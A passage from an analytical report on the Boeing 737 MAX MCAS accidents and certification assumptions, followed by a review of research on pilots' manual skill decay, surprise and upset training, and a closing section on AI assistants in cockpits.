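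A pilot could reverse the movement with the electric trim switches on the control wheel. To stop MCAS for good, the pilot had to use the cutout switches behind the thrust levers, which disconnected the trim motor, and then trim by turning a wheel by hand. Pulling back on the control column interrupted automatic nose-down trim on earlier 737s, but it did not stop MCAS. Boeing disabled this feature while MCAS was active because MCAS had to work when a pilot was pulling the nose up. On the A300 at Nagoya, too, a reaction that usually stopped the automation failed to stop it.

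### What Boeing assumed and what it tested

The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (ASR-19-01, 2019) lists four assumptions behind Boeing's assessment: pilots would readily recognise unwanted trim and counter it with normal control movements; doing so would not take exceptional skill or strength; they would immediately trim away any heavy force on the column; and they would follow the memorised procedures they had been trained in. Boeing used these assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with FAA guidance. According to KNKT, the three-second figure also followed FAA guidance.

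Boeing therefore classed an unwanted MCAS activation as "major", the second mildest of four categories. Only the two more serious categories required a detailed analysis of how individual failures could cause the hazard, so Boeing did not do one. KNKT thinks such an analysis could have identified the weakness in the design.

Boeing had pilots respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator. They saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop, and felt the column become heavier. But Boeing moved the stabilizer directly instead of simulating a faulty sensor, so the pilots did not encounter the fault's other effects, including a stall warning and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

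The tests also left out repeated activations. Boeing's engineers and test pilots had discussed these and judged them no worse than a single activation, because they expected pilots to trim out each movement.

In March 2016, Boeing raised the limit on a single activation from 0.6 degrees to 2.5 degrees at low speeds. KNKT concluded that Boeing had never tested the full 2.5 degrees in the simulator. Its report is inconsistent on this point, because it also includes Boeing's account that pilots had evaluated the low-speed case in the simulator and rated it "minor".

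### How far the stabilizer moves

Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019) quotes KNKT's figure of up to 0.81 degrees for a three-second activation. That is 0.27 degrees per second, so for a single activation:

stabilizer movement = 0.27° per second × seconds before the pilot responds, up to the limit

| Pilot responds after | Movement with the original 0.6° limit | Movement with the 2.5° limit |
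|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 0.6° | 0.81° |
| 5 seconds | 0.6° | 1.35° |
| 10 seconds | 0.6° | 2.5° |

Under the original limit, MCAS would stop by itself after about 2.2 seconds, so a pilot who responded slowly would face no more unwanted trim than one who responded in three seconds. It could run for more than nine seconds under the new limit, so the amount of unwanted trim depended on how quickly the pilot responded.

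On flight 610, the captain began trimming nose-up about 11 seconds after the first activation started. By then the activation had finished and had moved the stabilizer from 6.1 to 3.8 units on the cockpit's trim scale. A unit is about one degree, so this movement of about 2.3 degrees was close to the calculated maximum.

With repeated activations, the pilot's corrections matter as well:

total mis-trim = number of activations × (nose-down movement − nose-up correction)

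A pilot who fully reverses every activation returns the aircraft to trim, however slowly he responds. If he responds in three seconds each time but reverses only half the movement, the aircraft will be about 2.4 degrees out of trim after six activations, almost as much as after one full, unopposed activation.

KNKT's log of flight 610 shows that the crew usually missed the three-second target, even after many MCAS activations in a row. MCAS activated 21 times in just over five minutes before the captain handed over control. The crew interrupted almost all of these activations, which lasted about 4.6 seconds on average, and only five lasted three seconds or less. But the crew reversed most of the trim movement, and the trim readings in the log stayed between about 4.5 and 6.3 units.

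The first officer then took over and made shorter corrections. The trim was at 5.4 units before the first activation in this table.

| Time (UTC) | MCAS ran for | First officer trimmed nose-up for | Trim afterwards | Recorded pull on the column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23:31:00 | 8 s | 1 s | 3.5 units | – |
| 23:31:15 | 3 s | 5 s in total | 3.4 units | 65 lb |
| 23:31:27 | 8 s | 2 s | 1.3 units | 82 lb |
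| 23:31:43 | 4 s | 2 s | 0.3 units, before his correction | 93 lb |

Certification rules allow a maximum two-handed pull of 75 pounds for a short time. The first officer was pulling harder than that, but the aircraft was soon descending at more than 10,000 feet per minute. AirInsight reproduces the investigators' conclusion that, contrary to Boeing's assumption, the elevator alone could not counter the accumulated mis-trim.

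### Three flights with false sensor readings

A different crew had landed the same aircraft safely with the same fault the day before. After this became known, Roger Cox, a retired NTSB investigator, told Fortune (2018) that he wanted to know why only the first crew had coped.

| | Lion Air 43, 28 October 2018 | Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018 | Ethiopian 302, 10 March 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the left sensor | Read about 20° higher than the right | Read about 20° higher than the right | Read about 59° higher than the right |
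| Main alerts | Stick shaker, speed and altitude disagreements | The same | The same, plus a master caution |
| First MCAS activation | 10 seconds | 10 seconds | 9 seconds |
| Crew's first correction with the trim switches | Countered the movement | Began 1 second after it ended | Began 3 seconds after it ended, and reversed only part of it |
| Cutout switches | Used after several activations, turned back on briefly, then left off until landing | Not used | Used after the second activation, but evidently back on before the final dive |
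| Outcome | Landed in Jakarta | Crashed, killing all 189 on board | Crashed, killing all 157 on board |

One bad sensor caused several alerts because several systems used its readings. The stick shaker indicated a stall and the messages indicated unreliable instruments, but no alert showed the crew that the stabilizer was moving when it shouldn't.

On flight 610, the captain asked for the memorised steps for unreliable airspeed about a minute after take-off. The first officer had trouble finding the checklist and began reading it more than three and a half minutes later. As he worked through it, MCAS kept activating, and he was also answering controllers, who repeatedly gave the flight new headings.

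The crew extended the flaps, which stopped MCAS from operating, apparently without realising it would. They left the flaps out for almost two minutes, then retracted them with no recorded discussion, and MCAS resumed.

The crew of flight 43 had divided the work better. The captain compared the displays with the standby instrument, concluded his own were wrong, and gave control to the first officer, whose displays were right. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit warned them when the aircraft began to dive. After three automatic nose-down movements, the first officer said the column was too heavy to hold back, and the captain decided the stabilizer was running away.

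He used the cutout switches more than two minutes after telling controllers that his instruments had failed. Even the crew who landed safely therefore took far longer than a few seconds to identify the problem. They had time because they kept the aircraft under control.

The captain told an engineer that the instruments had disagreed, but did not mention the stick shaker or the cutout switches. His electronic report said that the trim had run in the wrong direction, but the airline's safety department did not acknowledge it until around 08:30 the next morning, about two hours after flight 610 took off.

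The Ethiopian crew used the correct switches, but the aircraft was still out of trim. They had to keep pulling on the column, and trimming by hand did not work. About 32 seconds before the crash, the flight recorder registered two brief electric trim inputs, which suggests that the crew had turned the motor back on. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

### What pilots had been told

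According to a presentation published by the Norwegian research institute SINTEF (2020), neither the pilots' manuals nor the aircraft's manuals mentioned the new system before the first accident. Pilots who already flew the previous 737 could qualify on the MAX with a computer-based differences course, without simulator training.

Boeing was relying on these pilots to recognise a runaway stabilizer. They had learned the procedure for it on the older 737, but according to KNKT the transition course did not cover it again. MCAS also looked different from the continuous runaway Boeing expected, because it stopped whenever the pilots trimmed and then started again. A moving trim wheel was not unusual in itself, since another automatic function of the 737 often moves the stabilizer during take-off and climb.

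An alert for disagreeing angle-of-attack sensors might have helped. Boeing meant it to be standard, but because of a software error it worked only on aircraft with a separate optional feature, which Lion Air had not bought. The alert would have drawn attention to the failed sensor, though a crew who had never heard of MCAS would still have had to work out that the sensor was affecting the trim.

On 7 November 2018, the FAA issued an emergency directive about faulty angle-of-attack readings. The agency warned of repeated nose-down trim and told pilots to set the stabilizer trim switches to cutout and leave them there for the rest of the flight. The Ethiopian crew therefore had access to guidance that the Lion Air crews lacked. This may explain why the Ethiopian crew used the cutout switches quickly, but it did not prevent the accident.

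### The dispute over the crews

Ethiopia's final report, published in December 2022, led to a dispute over how much the crew had contributed to the crash. The NTSB took the unusual step of publishing its own comments after the Ethiopian investigators left them out of the report (NTSB, 2022). The board agreed that MCAS had played a central part, but wanted the probable cause to include the crew's inadequate use of electric trim and poor management of engine thrust. It also criticised the airline for not ensuring that its crews were ready to use the procedure in the November 2018 guidance.

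The French investigators similarly accepted the Ethiopian conclusions about MCAS but wanted more analysis of the crew's performance, especially between the sensor failure and the first MCAS activation (BEA, 2023). Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that some people involved in the investigation thought pilot performance had played a greater role than the design.

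The criticism of the crew has some merit. The electric trim switches worked, and the captain could have held them longer before the crew disconnected the motor. The engines stayed near take-off power, so the aircraft accelerated, and the trim wheel becomes harder to turn by hand as speed increases. Leaving the crew's decisions out of an accident report also makes it harder to train other pilots to do better.

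These criticisms do not justify Boeing's assumption. The NTSB found that the crews on all three flights, including the one that landed safely, did not respond as Boeing had assumed. Three flights are too few to estimate how often crews would fail, but they show that Boeing could not rely on the assumed response.

In KNKT's simulator tests, pilots who knew what was coming could solve the problem with the runaway stabilizer procedure. When they copied the brief trim inputs made on flight 610, they could not hold altitude and found it hard to finish the airspeed checklist. A competent crew could therefore recover, but the design relied too heavily on the crew finding the right procedure among several alerts.

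ASR-19-01 makes recommendations about certification and does not settle who was to blame. The NTSB said that the report did not analyse the pilots' actions. The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, described the problem as a gap between the assumptions and what the crews faced.

### The redesign and the new law

The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020, after a 20-month grounding. The new software compares both angle-of-attack sensors and disables MCAS for the rest of the flight if their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees with the flaps retracted. MCAS can activate only once each time the angle becomes too high, and it can no longer move the stabilizer further than a pilot can counter with the column. The FAA also required a working sensor-disagreement alert, revised checklists and simulator training.

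The redesign makes the pilot's response time much less important. If MCAS activates wrongly, the movement does not accumulate, and the pilot can hold the nose up while working out what has happened. Comparing two sensors cannot show which one is wrong, but this is unnecessary because the aircraft can fly safely without MCAS. The comparison would miss a failure that affected both sensors in the same way, as can happen with the airspeed probes on an Airbus, but the limits on movement would still apply.

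In December 2020, Congress changed the certification process through the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change the flight path without a command from the crew. The Act also called for an expert review of the FAA's and manufacturers' assumptions about how pilots respond.

The Act required new airliner designs to have alerting systems that help crews decide what to do first. Congress later exempted the remaining MAX models from the deadline but required other improvements, including a way to silence a false stall warning. Such a warning continued for about 96 minutes on flight 43, and the captain said the noise made communication difficult.

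The NTSB had asked the FAA for validated methods for testing assumptions about pilots' responses. A single average response time would not be enough. The airline pilots in Landman's stall experiment took about twice as long to respond when the stall was unexpected. Their average of 4.1 seconds exceeds Boeing's assumption, even though they faced one clear problem rather than several conflicting alerts.

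In Chen and colleagues' 2026 simulator study, startle slowed pilots by only a fraction of a second, so startle alone probably does not explain most of the 11 seconds before the captain of flight 610 first used the trim switches. He was also dealing with a stick shaker, disagreeing instruments and a radio call about his altitude, so a realistic test would have to include all of these.

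## Loss of skill, and training to recover from failures

The redesigned MAX depends less on fast pilot responses, but an autopilot can still disconnect on any flight and leave a pilot to do work that the automation normally does. The pilot needs hand-eye skill to scan the instruments and move the controls to hold a height, speed and course. The pilot also needs cognitive skill to keep track of the aircraft's position, remember the next step and work out what has failed. Experiments suggest that pilots lose cognitive skill sooner than hand-eye skill. These experiments all concern programmed automation, and none trained or tested pilots with a system built on machine learning.

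### What 16 airline pilots had kept

Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained people to fly on instruments, then tested them after four months without flying. Their hand-eye skills held up well, but they had become significantly worse at recalling procedures and keeping track of the flight. Airline pilots differ in that they fly all year but let the automation do most of the flying.

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines, who averaged about 17,800 flying hours. All had learned early in their careers to fly on "raw data", meaning by hand and without the flight director's steering commands. Eleven said they at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off and the flight director on. Only two ever switched both off to practise, and none practised navigating without the flight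 management computer.

The pilots flew an arrival, an approach and a missed approach in a simulator, at an airport most of them had never visited. The researchers counted an error when a pilot was more than 10 knots off an assigned speed, more than 300 feet off an assigned altitude, or so far off course that the needle reached the end of its scale.

| Error | Autopilot on | By hand, with flight director | By hand, without it |
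|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival: course | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Arrival: speed | 4 of 48 | 11 of 48 | 7 of 48 |
| Arrival: altitude | 1 of 48 | 5 of 48 | 5 of 48 |
| Approach: left or right of the path | – | 0 of 16 | 1 of 16 |
| Approach: above or below the path | – | 0 of 16 | 2 of 16 |
| Approach: speed | – | 0 of 48 | 3 of 48 |
| Approach: altitude | – | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| Missed approach: course | – | 1 of 16 | 2 of 16 |
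| Missed approach: speed | – | 2 of 32 | 12 of 32 |
| Missed approach: altitude | – | 0 of 16 | 1 of 16 |

The only significant difference between conditions was in speed control during the missed approach. The paper's text reports a higher error rate with the flight director, but its table shows the reverse. The table is probably right, since flying without steering commands is harder.

Next, the pilots had to navigate by radio beacons on the ground instead of using the flight management computer and its map.

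| Task without the flight management computer | Errors |
|---|---|
| Tune the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Fly to the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Keep to assigned altitudes | 5 of 32 |
| Keep to assigned speeds | 0 of 32 |
| Set the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
| Identify the point for abandoning the approach | 7 of 16 |
| Stay above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
| Fly the correct heading after abandoning the approach | 6 of 16 |

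Only one pilot completed all of this without an error. Pilots made the serious mistakes when they stopped checking the chart, lost track of their position or missed the next step. Four pilots read an altitude from the chart, said it aloud and then did not descend to it. The pilots could still work the radios, so they had not simply forgotten how to use the equipment.

Totaled across the tables, the error rate was 10% for flying by hand without the flight director (34 of 336) and 17% for navigating without the computer (27 of 160). The tasks were not equally hard, so these totals are a rough guide, but the contrast appears smaller than the words "kept" and "lost" imply.

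### Recognising a fault without solving it

Casner and colleagues also gave the pilots three instrument faults, after secretly disabling the system that would have announced them.

| | Altimeter lags | Heading indicator is wrong | All airspeed readings are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said something was wrong | 16 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Checked other instruments | 11 of 16 | 10 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
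| Diagnosed the fault | 13 of 16 | 9 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Result | 12 left their altitude | 6 left their heading | 15 triggered the stall warning |

Almost every pilot noticed each fault, but this was not enough to keep the aircraft on its path. Fifteen pilots worked out that the airspeed was unreliable, and 15 came close to a stall. At the first stall warning, 14 of the 16 lowered the nose but only five added power. Half the pilots had at most two warnings, and the others had between four and 13. Seven pilots had said that their airline's training at least sometimes included practice with puzzling instrument readings, but they did no better than the rest.

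About every two minutes during normal flight, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (correlation 0.56) and had more stall warnings during the airspeed fault (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their cognitive skills in use by following along while the computer navigates, and lose those skills if they let their minds wander. *Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015), a Flight Safety Foundation article, describes a companion study from the same simulator sessions. The study found that pilots did not always use the time the automation freed to plan ahead, and that their minds sometimes wandered when little was happening.

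The correlations fit this explanation, but they also fit a simpler one, that some people are more easily distracted whether the automation is working or failing. The experiment had no earlier scores for these pilots and no comparison group with less automation, so it could not measure how much skill they had lost.

### Why other studies found that hand flying fades

Two other studies link hand-flying skill to recent practice. Ebbatson, Harris and colleagues (2010) reported that airline pilots' very recent hand-flying experience was related to how they moved the controls. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) asked 126 randomly selected airline pilots to fly a raw-data approach. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings a month, followed the path less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying hours or time since flight school did.

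These results conflict with those of Casner and colleagues less than they seem to, because the studies measured different things. Haslbeck and Hoermann averaged how far pilots strayed from the path, while Casner and colleagues counted only large deviations. A pilot who let the needle drift halfway across its scale on every approach would score badly on the first measure but perfectly on the second. Ebbatson and colleagues also examined the pattern of control movements, which can change before the flight path does.

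With 16 pilots, only two of whom ever practised on raw data, Casner and colleagues had almost no chance of detecting a benefit from such practice. Haslbeck and Hoermann had a much larger sample and compared short-haul and long-haul fleets, whose pilots get different amounts of practice. But fleets also differ in aircraft type, schedules and fatigue, so practice may not explain the whole gap in performance. Judging from the three studies, experienced pilots probably stay safe at ordinary hand flying but become less precise without practice. None of the three shows how much precision a pilot can lose before it matters in an emergency.

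More recent work has tried to calculate how often pilots need to practise. Leonidov (2025), in *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*, uses a forgetting curve:

R(t) = R(0) × e^(−λt)

Here R(0) is the pilot's skill at the start, R(t) is what remains after t months without practice, and λ is the rate of forgetting. Leonidov assumes that cognitive skill falls by 30% in four months, which makes λ about 0.089 per month. Skill would then fall to 80% of its starting level, Leonidov's minimum, after about 2.5 months. If the decline were 15% in four months, skill would reach that minimum after about 5.5 months.

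The result therefore depends on the 30% decline, which Leonidov attributes to Casner and colleagues but which does not appear in their paper. They do report that mind wandering accounted for roughly 30% of the variation in navigation errors, and they describe the four-month gap in the 1971 study, so Leonidov may have combined the two. The curve is a reasonable way to think about practice intervals, but it does not yet justify a particular interval.

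Leonidov also counted 73 loss-of-control accidents and incidents in safety reports covering 2010–2024 and found that 41 (56%) involved a manual-skill factor. His definition of that factor includes recognising the aircraft's state too late. Even a pilot with excellent hand-eye skill can make that mistake, so the 56% is not a measure of poor hand flying.

### Why a rehearsed failure may not prepare a crew

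Airline pilots practise emergencies regularly, but they often know which one is coming. Casner, Geven and Kent Williams tested whether this matters in an experiment published in 2013. They gave 18 airline pilots three events from the standard training syllabus: a stall, wind shear (a sudden change in the wind) and an engine failure on take-off. Each pilot faced each event both in the form familiar from training and in a less predictable one.

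The pilots responded appropriately and much alike when the events came in their familiar form, but less appropriately and with wide variation when the same events came unexpectedly. The researchers concluded that standard training gives pilots plenty of practice at responding to an event but little at recognising it and choosing a response. Landman's later stall experiment supports this, because surprise disrupted a procedure the pilots had just practised.

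It is hard to keep a training scenario secret within an airline. Landman describes a recurrent training session in which Boeing 737 crews received a bomb warning in cruise, followed by an explosion that caused an elevator runaway. Seventeen of the 38 pilots had already heard about the scenario from colleagues.

The kind of flying some pilots do may prepare them better for failures. AeroSafety World's *Managing the Unexpected* describes a Chinese study of 16 pilots in an Airbus A320 simulator, in which airline pilots took nearly twice as long as test pilots to react to signs of unreliable airspeed. Test pilots regularly deal with unusual aircraft behaviour, which may explain the difference. But people who become test pilots may also have faster reactions to begin with, so the result does not show that airline pilots would become as fast with the same training.

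The FAA funded a research programme on this problem that reviewed earlier studies, interviewed pilots and developed a training plan. Its central idea is resilience, the ability to adapt when no procedure fits. Cruit, Kochan and colleagues (2022) describe the interviews in *Air Carrier Training Recommendations to Address Limitations of Pilot Procedures*. They spoke to 50 airline pilots for about an hour each. The pilots most often named system failures as surprising, followed by environmental events such as icing, and then the behaviour of crew members or passengers.

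When no checklist fitted, the pilots said they adapted a known procedure, used their knowledge of the system or drew on a similar experience. One had traced smoke to an electrical fire because of earlier experience with one. Many described "winding the clock", pilots' slang for taking time to think before acting. They wanted more simulator sessions with unexpected events.

Those interviewed also said that pilots generally handle unexpected events well, though some do so better than others. That is more favourable than the 2013 experiment suggests, but both may be true because most surprises in service are mild and crews have time to deal with them. Cruit and colleagues acknowledge that interviews do not measure performance, and recommend testing the training in a simulator. *Unraveling the Unexpected* (*Human Factors*, May 2026) set out to answer similar questions: which events pilots find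 most unexpected, how they manage them and how training could improve. The answers can help instructors choose scenarios, but pilots' performance must be tested to show whether the training works.

### Practising without being told what comes next

Landman, van Oorschot and colleagues (2018), in *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events*, ran such a test with 20 airline pilots in a simulated Piper Seneca. Each pilot flew 14 practice runs with an engine or rudder failure. Ten pilots knew in advance what would fail and how to respond, and they practised similar failures one after another. The other ten knew only that something would go wrong, and they learned what the failure was only after their first attempt in each pair of runs. Their failures came in mixed order, and the timing, wind and affected side varied.

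All the pilots then faced a new situation. The right engine slowly lost most of its power on take-off, and later the rudder became much less effective. With unequal thrust, the aircraft tends to turn and roll, and the controls can counter this only above a certain speed. A pilot therefore had to approach faster than usual, or descend more steeply with little power. The earlier practice had covered this principle but had not included a landing like this one.

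| | Varied practice | Predictable practice |
|---|---|---|
| Landed on the runway | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Landed elsewhere | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Lost control | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Average throttle on slowing to the critical speed | 19% | 56% |
| Share of the last part of the flight with unequal throttle settings that helped | 46% | 18% |

Three pilots in the predictable group responded to a loss of roll control by adding power, which made it worse. The varied group seems to have understood the principle better. Its pilots also rated the events as easier to understand, but they did not identify the failures significantly faster.

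Before this flight, both groups had faced an unrelated fault in which the airspeed reading fell steadily below the true speed. The varied group identified it in an average of 118 seconds and the predictable group in 136, but the difference was not significant. Varied practice therefore seems to have taught the pilots to apply what they had practised to a new case, but the experiment provides no good evidence that it made them better at handling surprises in general.

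The varied group progressed more slowly during practice, generally taking longer to name the failures. The benefit was large given only about half an hour of flying, but the test followed almost immediately, and nobody checked whether the improvement lasted. Because the researchers changed several things at once, they cannot say whether the benefit came from the secrecy, the variation or the mixed order.

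### Upset-recovery training

Upset-recovery training prepares pilots for an aircraft in an extreme attitude or at an unsafe speed. The FAA's usual thresholds for an upset are a nose more than 25 degrees up or 10 degrees down, or a bank of more than 45 degrees. Training covers how to avoid an upset, how to recognise one and how to recover. The FAA's basic stall recovery has six steps:

1. Disconnect the autopilot and autothrottle, so that they cannot work against the recovery.
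2. Lower the nose until the stall warning stops, using trim if the control column is not enough.
3. Roll the wings level.
4. Adjust engine power as needed.
5. Retract the speedbrakes.
6. Return to the intended flight path.

Lowering the nose should come before adding a lot of power, because it corrects the cause of the stall directly, while adding the power first can push the nose further up, as it did at Nagoya. In older training, pilots were often judged by how little height they lost, which encouraged them to add power while holding the nose up.

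For other upsets, the pilot first confirms what the aircraft is doing. If the nose is very high, the pilot pushes it down and may bank the aircraft to help the nose drop. If the nose is low and the aircraft is banked, the pilot rolls level before pulling up, because pulling in a steep bank mostly tightens the turn.

Simulators cannot reproduce the sustained forces of a real upset, and many behaved unrealistically in a full stall until regulators required better models. A pilot who practises on a poor model may learn a response that would not work in the aircraft.

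### Evidence-based training

Traditional checks repeat much the same list of manoeuvres. Evidence-based training, which the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) set out in a 2013 manual, concentrates instead on competencies such as manual control, communication and problem-solving. Its designers chose the topics from accident reports, flight data and training results. A typical module has three phases:

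1. **Evaluation.** The crew fly a realistic scenario, and the instructor assesses their competencies.
2. **Manoeuvres.** The pilots practise demanding handling tasks, such as an engine failure on take-off, until they are proficient.
3. **Scenarios.** The crew deal with less predictable situations, which the instructor uses to work on the weaknesses seen earlier.

This should leave more time for recognising problems and deciding what to do, skills that pilots practise little in predictable checks. "Evidence-based" refers to how the designers chose the topics, and doesn't mean that a trial has shown that crews trained this way cope better. The scenarios also have to stay unpredictable, because pilots who hear about the bomb from colleagues can rehearse their response before the third phase.

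### Routines for managing startle

Several airlines and researchers have proposed short routines that a startled pilot can use in any emergency. Examples include Reset–Observe–Confirm, Breathe–Analyze–Decide, and Unload–Roll–Power, which takes its name from upset recovery. Landman notes that pilots rated Unload–Roll–Power 8.3 out of 10 on average, and that they gathered more information in a scenario at the end of a three-hour session. The evaluation did not show whether their decisions improved.

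Landman and colleagues designed a similar routine, called COOL, and measured its effect:

1. **Calm down.** Take a deep breath, sit upright, relax the shoulders and hands, and notice the force on the controls.
2. **Observe.** Call out pitch, speed, bank, altitude and vertical speed, and say what the aircraft is doing.
3. **Outline.** Name the fault or, if its cause is unclear, the general problem.
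4. **Lead.** Make a plan and follow it.

Twelve airline pilots learned COOL, and another 12 had similar training without it. The instructors told the COOL group that controlling the aircraft always came first. Each pilot then flew four scenarios alone: a flap that failed to extend, cargo that slid towards the tail and pitched the nose up, a false stall warning, and an unreliable airspeed reading.

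| | | COOL | No COOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate control | Kept the bank within 40° after the flap failure | 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| | Kept a safe speed after the flap failure | 7 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| | Kept the nose below 20° when the cargo moved | 2 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| | If not, lowered it below 20° within 10 seconds | 4 of 10 | 6 of 8 |
| | Lowered the nose at the stall warning | 10 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
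| Later decisions | Did not extend the uneven flaps further | 8 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| | Set the flaps or landing gear early, or left the flaps up, after the cargo moved | 4 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| | Flew higher for safety after the cargo moved | 5 of 11 | 1 of 11 |
| | Avoided a second steep pitch-up | 9 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| | Allowed a longer final approach | 8 of 12 | 5 of 12 |

Overall, the COOL group did significantly worse at immediate control but significantly better at later decisions. They were no better at diagnosing the faults and did not report less anxiety, so COOL may have improved their decisions by making them plan more carefully rather than by calming them.

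The routine can therefore delay urgent action. Recordings survived for eight of the COOL pilots who pitched up too far after the cargo moved, and five of those eight had begun calling out readings before they recovered. But premature callouts cannot explain all of the difference, because the COOL group also did worse in the flap failure, where no recording showed a pilot starting the callouts before recovering from a steep bank. Having to remember the routine may also have distracted pilots, especially those who knew the experimenters were listening for it. Some pilots suggested shortening the routine, or having only the pilot monitoring make the callouts.

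Whether a pause helps depends on what the aircraft is doing. On flight 447, a few seconds of deliberate observation could have helped, because the aircraft would at first have stayed close to its altitude without the pilot's inputs. When cargo pitches the nose up sharply, waiting that long makes recovery harder. Pilots need to practise telling these situations apart as well as practising the routine.

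Landman also tested an airline's simpler method, which takes less than ten seconds. The pilot looks out of the side window, turns slowly across both sets of instruments to face the other pilot, then turns back and assesses the situation. Crews learned it from an eight-minute video. According to the results, only nine of the 38 Boeing 737 pilots used it in the bomb scenario, but the chapter's summary gives 18.4%, which would be seven. Many doubted it would be useful in service.

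By contrast, pilots completed every step of COOL in about 90% of test flights. They had practised it in the simulator with feedback, had a reminder on the control column and knew that the experiment was about the routine. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of which routine is better, but it suggests that a short video is not enough to make pilots use one.

### What the rules require

In Leonidov's account of the rules in late 2025, upset training has been mandatory since 2019, both when pilots qualify on a new aircraft type and in recurrent training. The American rule, 14 CFR 121.423, requires airline pilots to practise the following in a simulator:

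- flying slowly by hand
- flying by hand without reliable airspeed
- flying a departure and an arrival by hand on instruments
- recovering from upsets and full stalls
- recovering from a bounced landing

These exercises cover several weaknesses seen on flight 447, but the rules require little hand flying between training sessions. American and European pilots generally need three take-offs and landings every 90 days to carry passengers, which they can complete with only a few minutes of hand flying each time. Leonidov points out that the rules do not require manual practice more often than the yearly proficiency check, and that checks do not consistently assess manual skill separately from managing the automation.

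Regulators otherwise rely on guidance. In 2013, the European regulator recommended that airlines include hand flying in recurrent training and encourage it on suitable flights. The FAA issued similar alerts in 2013 and 2017, and in 2022 it published broader advice on managing the flight path, which airlines do not have to follow. How much pilots fly by hand therefore depends heavily on their airline.

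More hand flying on ordinary flights takes up the attention of the pilot flying and gives the pilot monitoring more to check. Crews usually choose quiet airspace and good weather for it. Hand flying in these conditions maintains hand-eye skill, but if the flight director and map stay on, the pilot gets little practice at scanning raw instruments or working out the aircraft's position. Pilots also have little opportunity to hand fly at high altitude, because most airspace above 29,000 feet requires automatic altitude control in normal cruise. They have to learn high-altitude handling in a simulator.

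### Does simulator training work in a real emergency?

The best evidence that simulator training carries over to flight comes from upsets that researchers staged in real aircraft. Rodney Rogers and colleagues at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University gave student pilots classroom lessons and upset training on desktop simulators, then tested them in an aerobatic aeroplane. The trained students generally recovered better than untrained ones, but the students knew to expect upsets.

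In a NASA study published in 2002, Valerie Gawron tested 40 newly hired airline pilots in a modified Learjet that could simulate failures. All 40 recovered from a wind-shear upset, which airlines train for. Few knew how to use bank to recover from a nose-high attitude, and recoveries from stalls caused by icing were inadequate. This suggests that training helps with the events it covers, though the wind-shear upset may also have been easier.

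Neither study tested unexpected automation failures on airline flights, nor did the experiments on varied practice and COOL. A PsyPost article on an eye-tracking study by David O'Hare and Lana Kinney includes a warning that real events can confuse pilots however often they have rehearsed them. This is a plausible opinion about how well training transfers to real events, but not a measurement. Landman proposes first testing these methods in airlines' own simulator training, then reviewing how trained pilots performed in service.

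Accidents are too rare to use in comparing pilots who have taken a training course with those who haven't, but smaller surprises, such as an autopilot disconnecting, happen often enough. An airline could give a new course to randomly chosen pilots first and compare them with colleagues flying the same aircraft on the same routes. Flight recorder data could show how far the aircraft strayed after an autopilot disconnected and how quickly the pilots corrected it.

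## AI assistants in the cockpit and how control passes back from them

An AI assistant is a cockpit system built on machine learning that advises the pilot or carries out tasks. As of late 2026, no passenger airline is known to let one fly its aircraft in ordinary service. There is therefore little evidence about what pilots would do when one fails, and much of it comes from simulators or from mock assistants that researchers presented as intelligent.

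### From advising to flying

The European regulator, EASA, classifies AI systems mainly by how much authority people keep.

| EASA level | What the AI does | Who has the final say |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Gathers or organises information | The pilot |
| 1B | Suggests decisions or actions | The pilot |
| 2A | Carries out tasks that the pilot assigns and monitors | The pilot |
| 2B | Works with the pilot towards a shared goal, and can help decide who does what | Shared, but the pilot can override it |
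| 3A | Decides and acts by itself | The AI, unless a person overrides it |
| 3B | Decides and acts by itself | The AI |

Level 1 systems give advice, and a few are in service away from the flight controls. SITA's OptiClimb, for example, uses machine learning to recommend climb speeds that save fuel. A poor recommendation would mostly waste fuel.

AI assistants for emergencies are still being tested. Stanford University and the US Air Force Test Pilot School are evaluating one meant to help with in-flight emergencies and unknown faults, according to FlightGlobal. Twenty-four military test pilots used it on an iPad aboard a Learjet 25 while dealing with ambiguous failures, as Aeronautics Magazine's *Air Force Tests AI Copilot to Reduce Pilot Workload* reports. In Europe, 21 commercial pilots tried AIR-DA, an assistant by Collins Aerospace and Boeing, in a cockpit simulator in autumn 2025. Researchers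 studied how AIR-DA affected workload and awareness, and how much pilots need to know about the AI before they trust it, according to CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots*.

Merlin Pilot, from the Boston company Merlin, spans several levels. For cargo aircraft, Merlin (2026) describes a system that works alongside the crew, monitoring equipment and surroundings and handling communications. The company also wants the system to fly from take-off to touchdown. In July 2026 the system landed an aircraft autonomously at the Oshkosh air show, according to Walsh (2026) in *Merlin Completes Autonomous Landing At EAA AirVenture Oshkosh*. The company reports hundreds of test flights. A version for the C-130J military transport passed a preliminary design review in March but has not yet been flight-tested.

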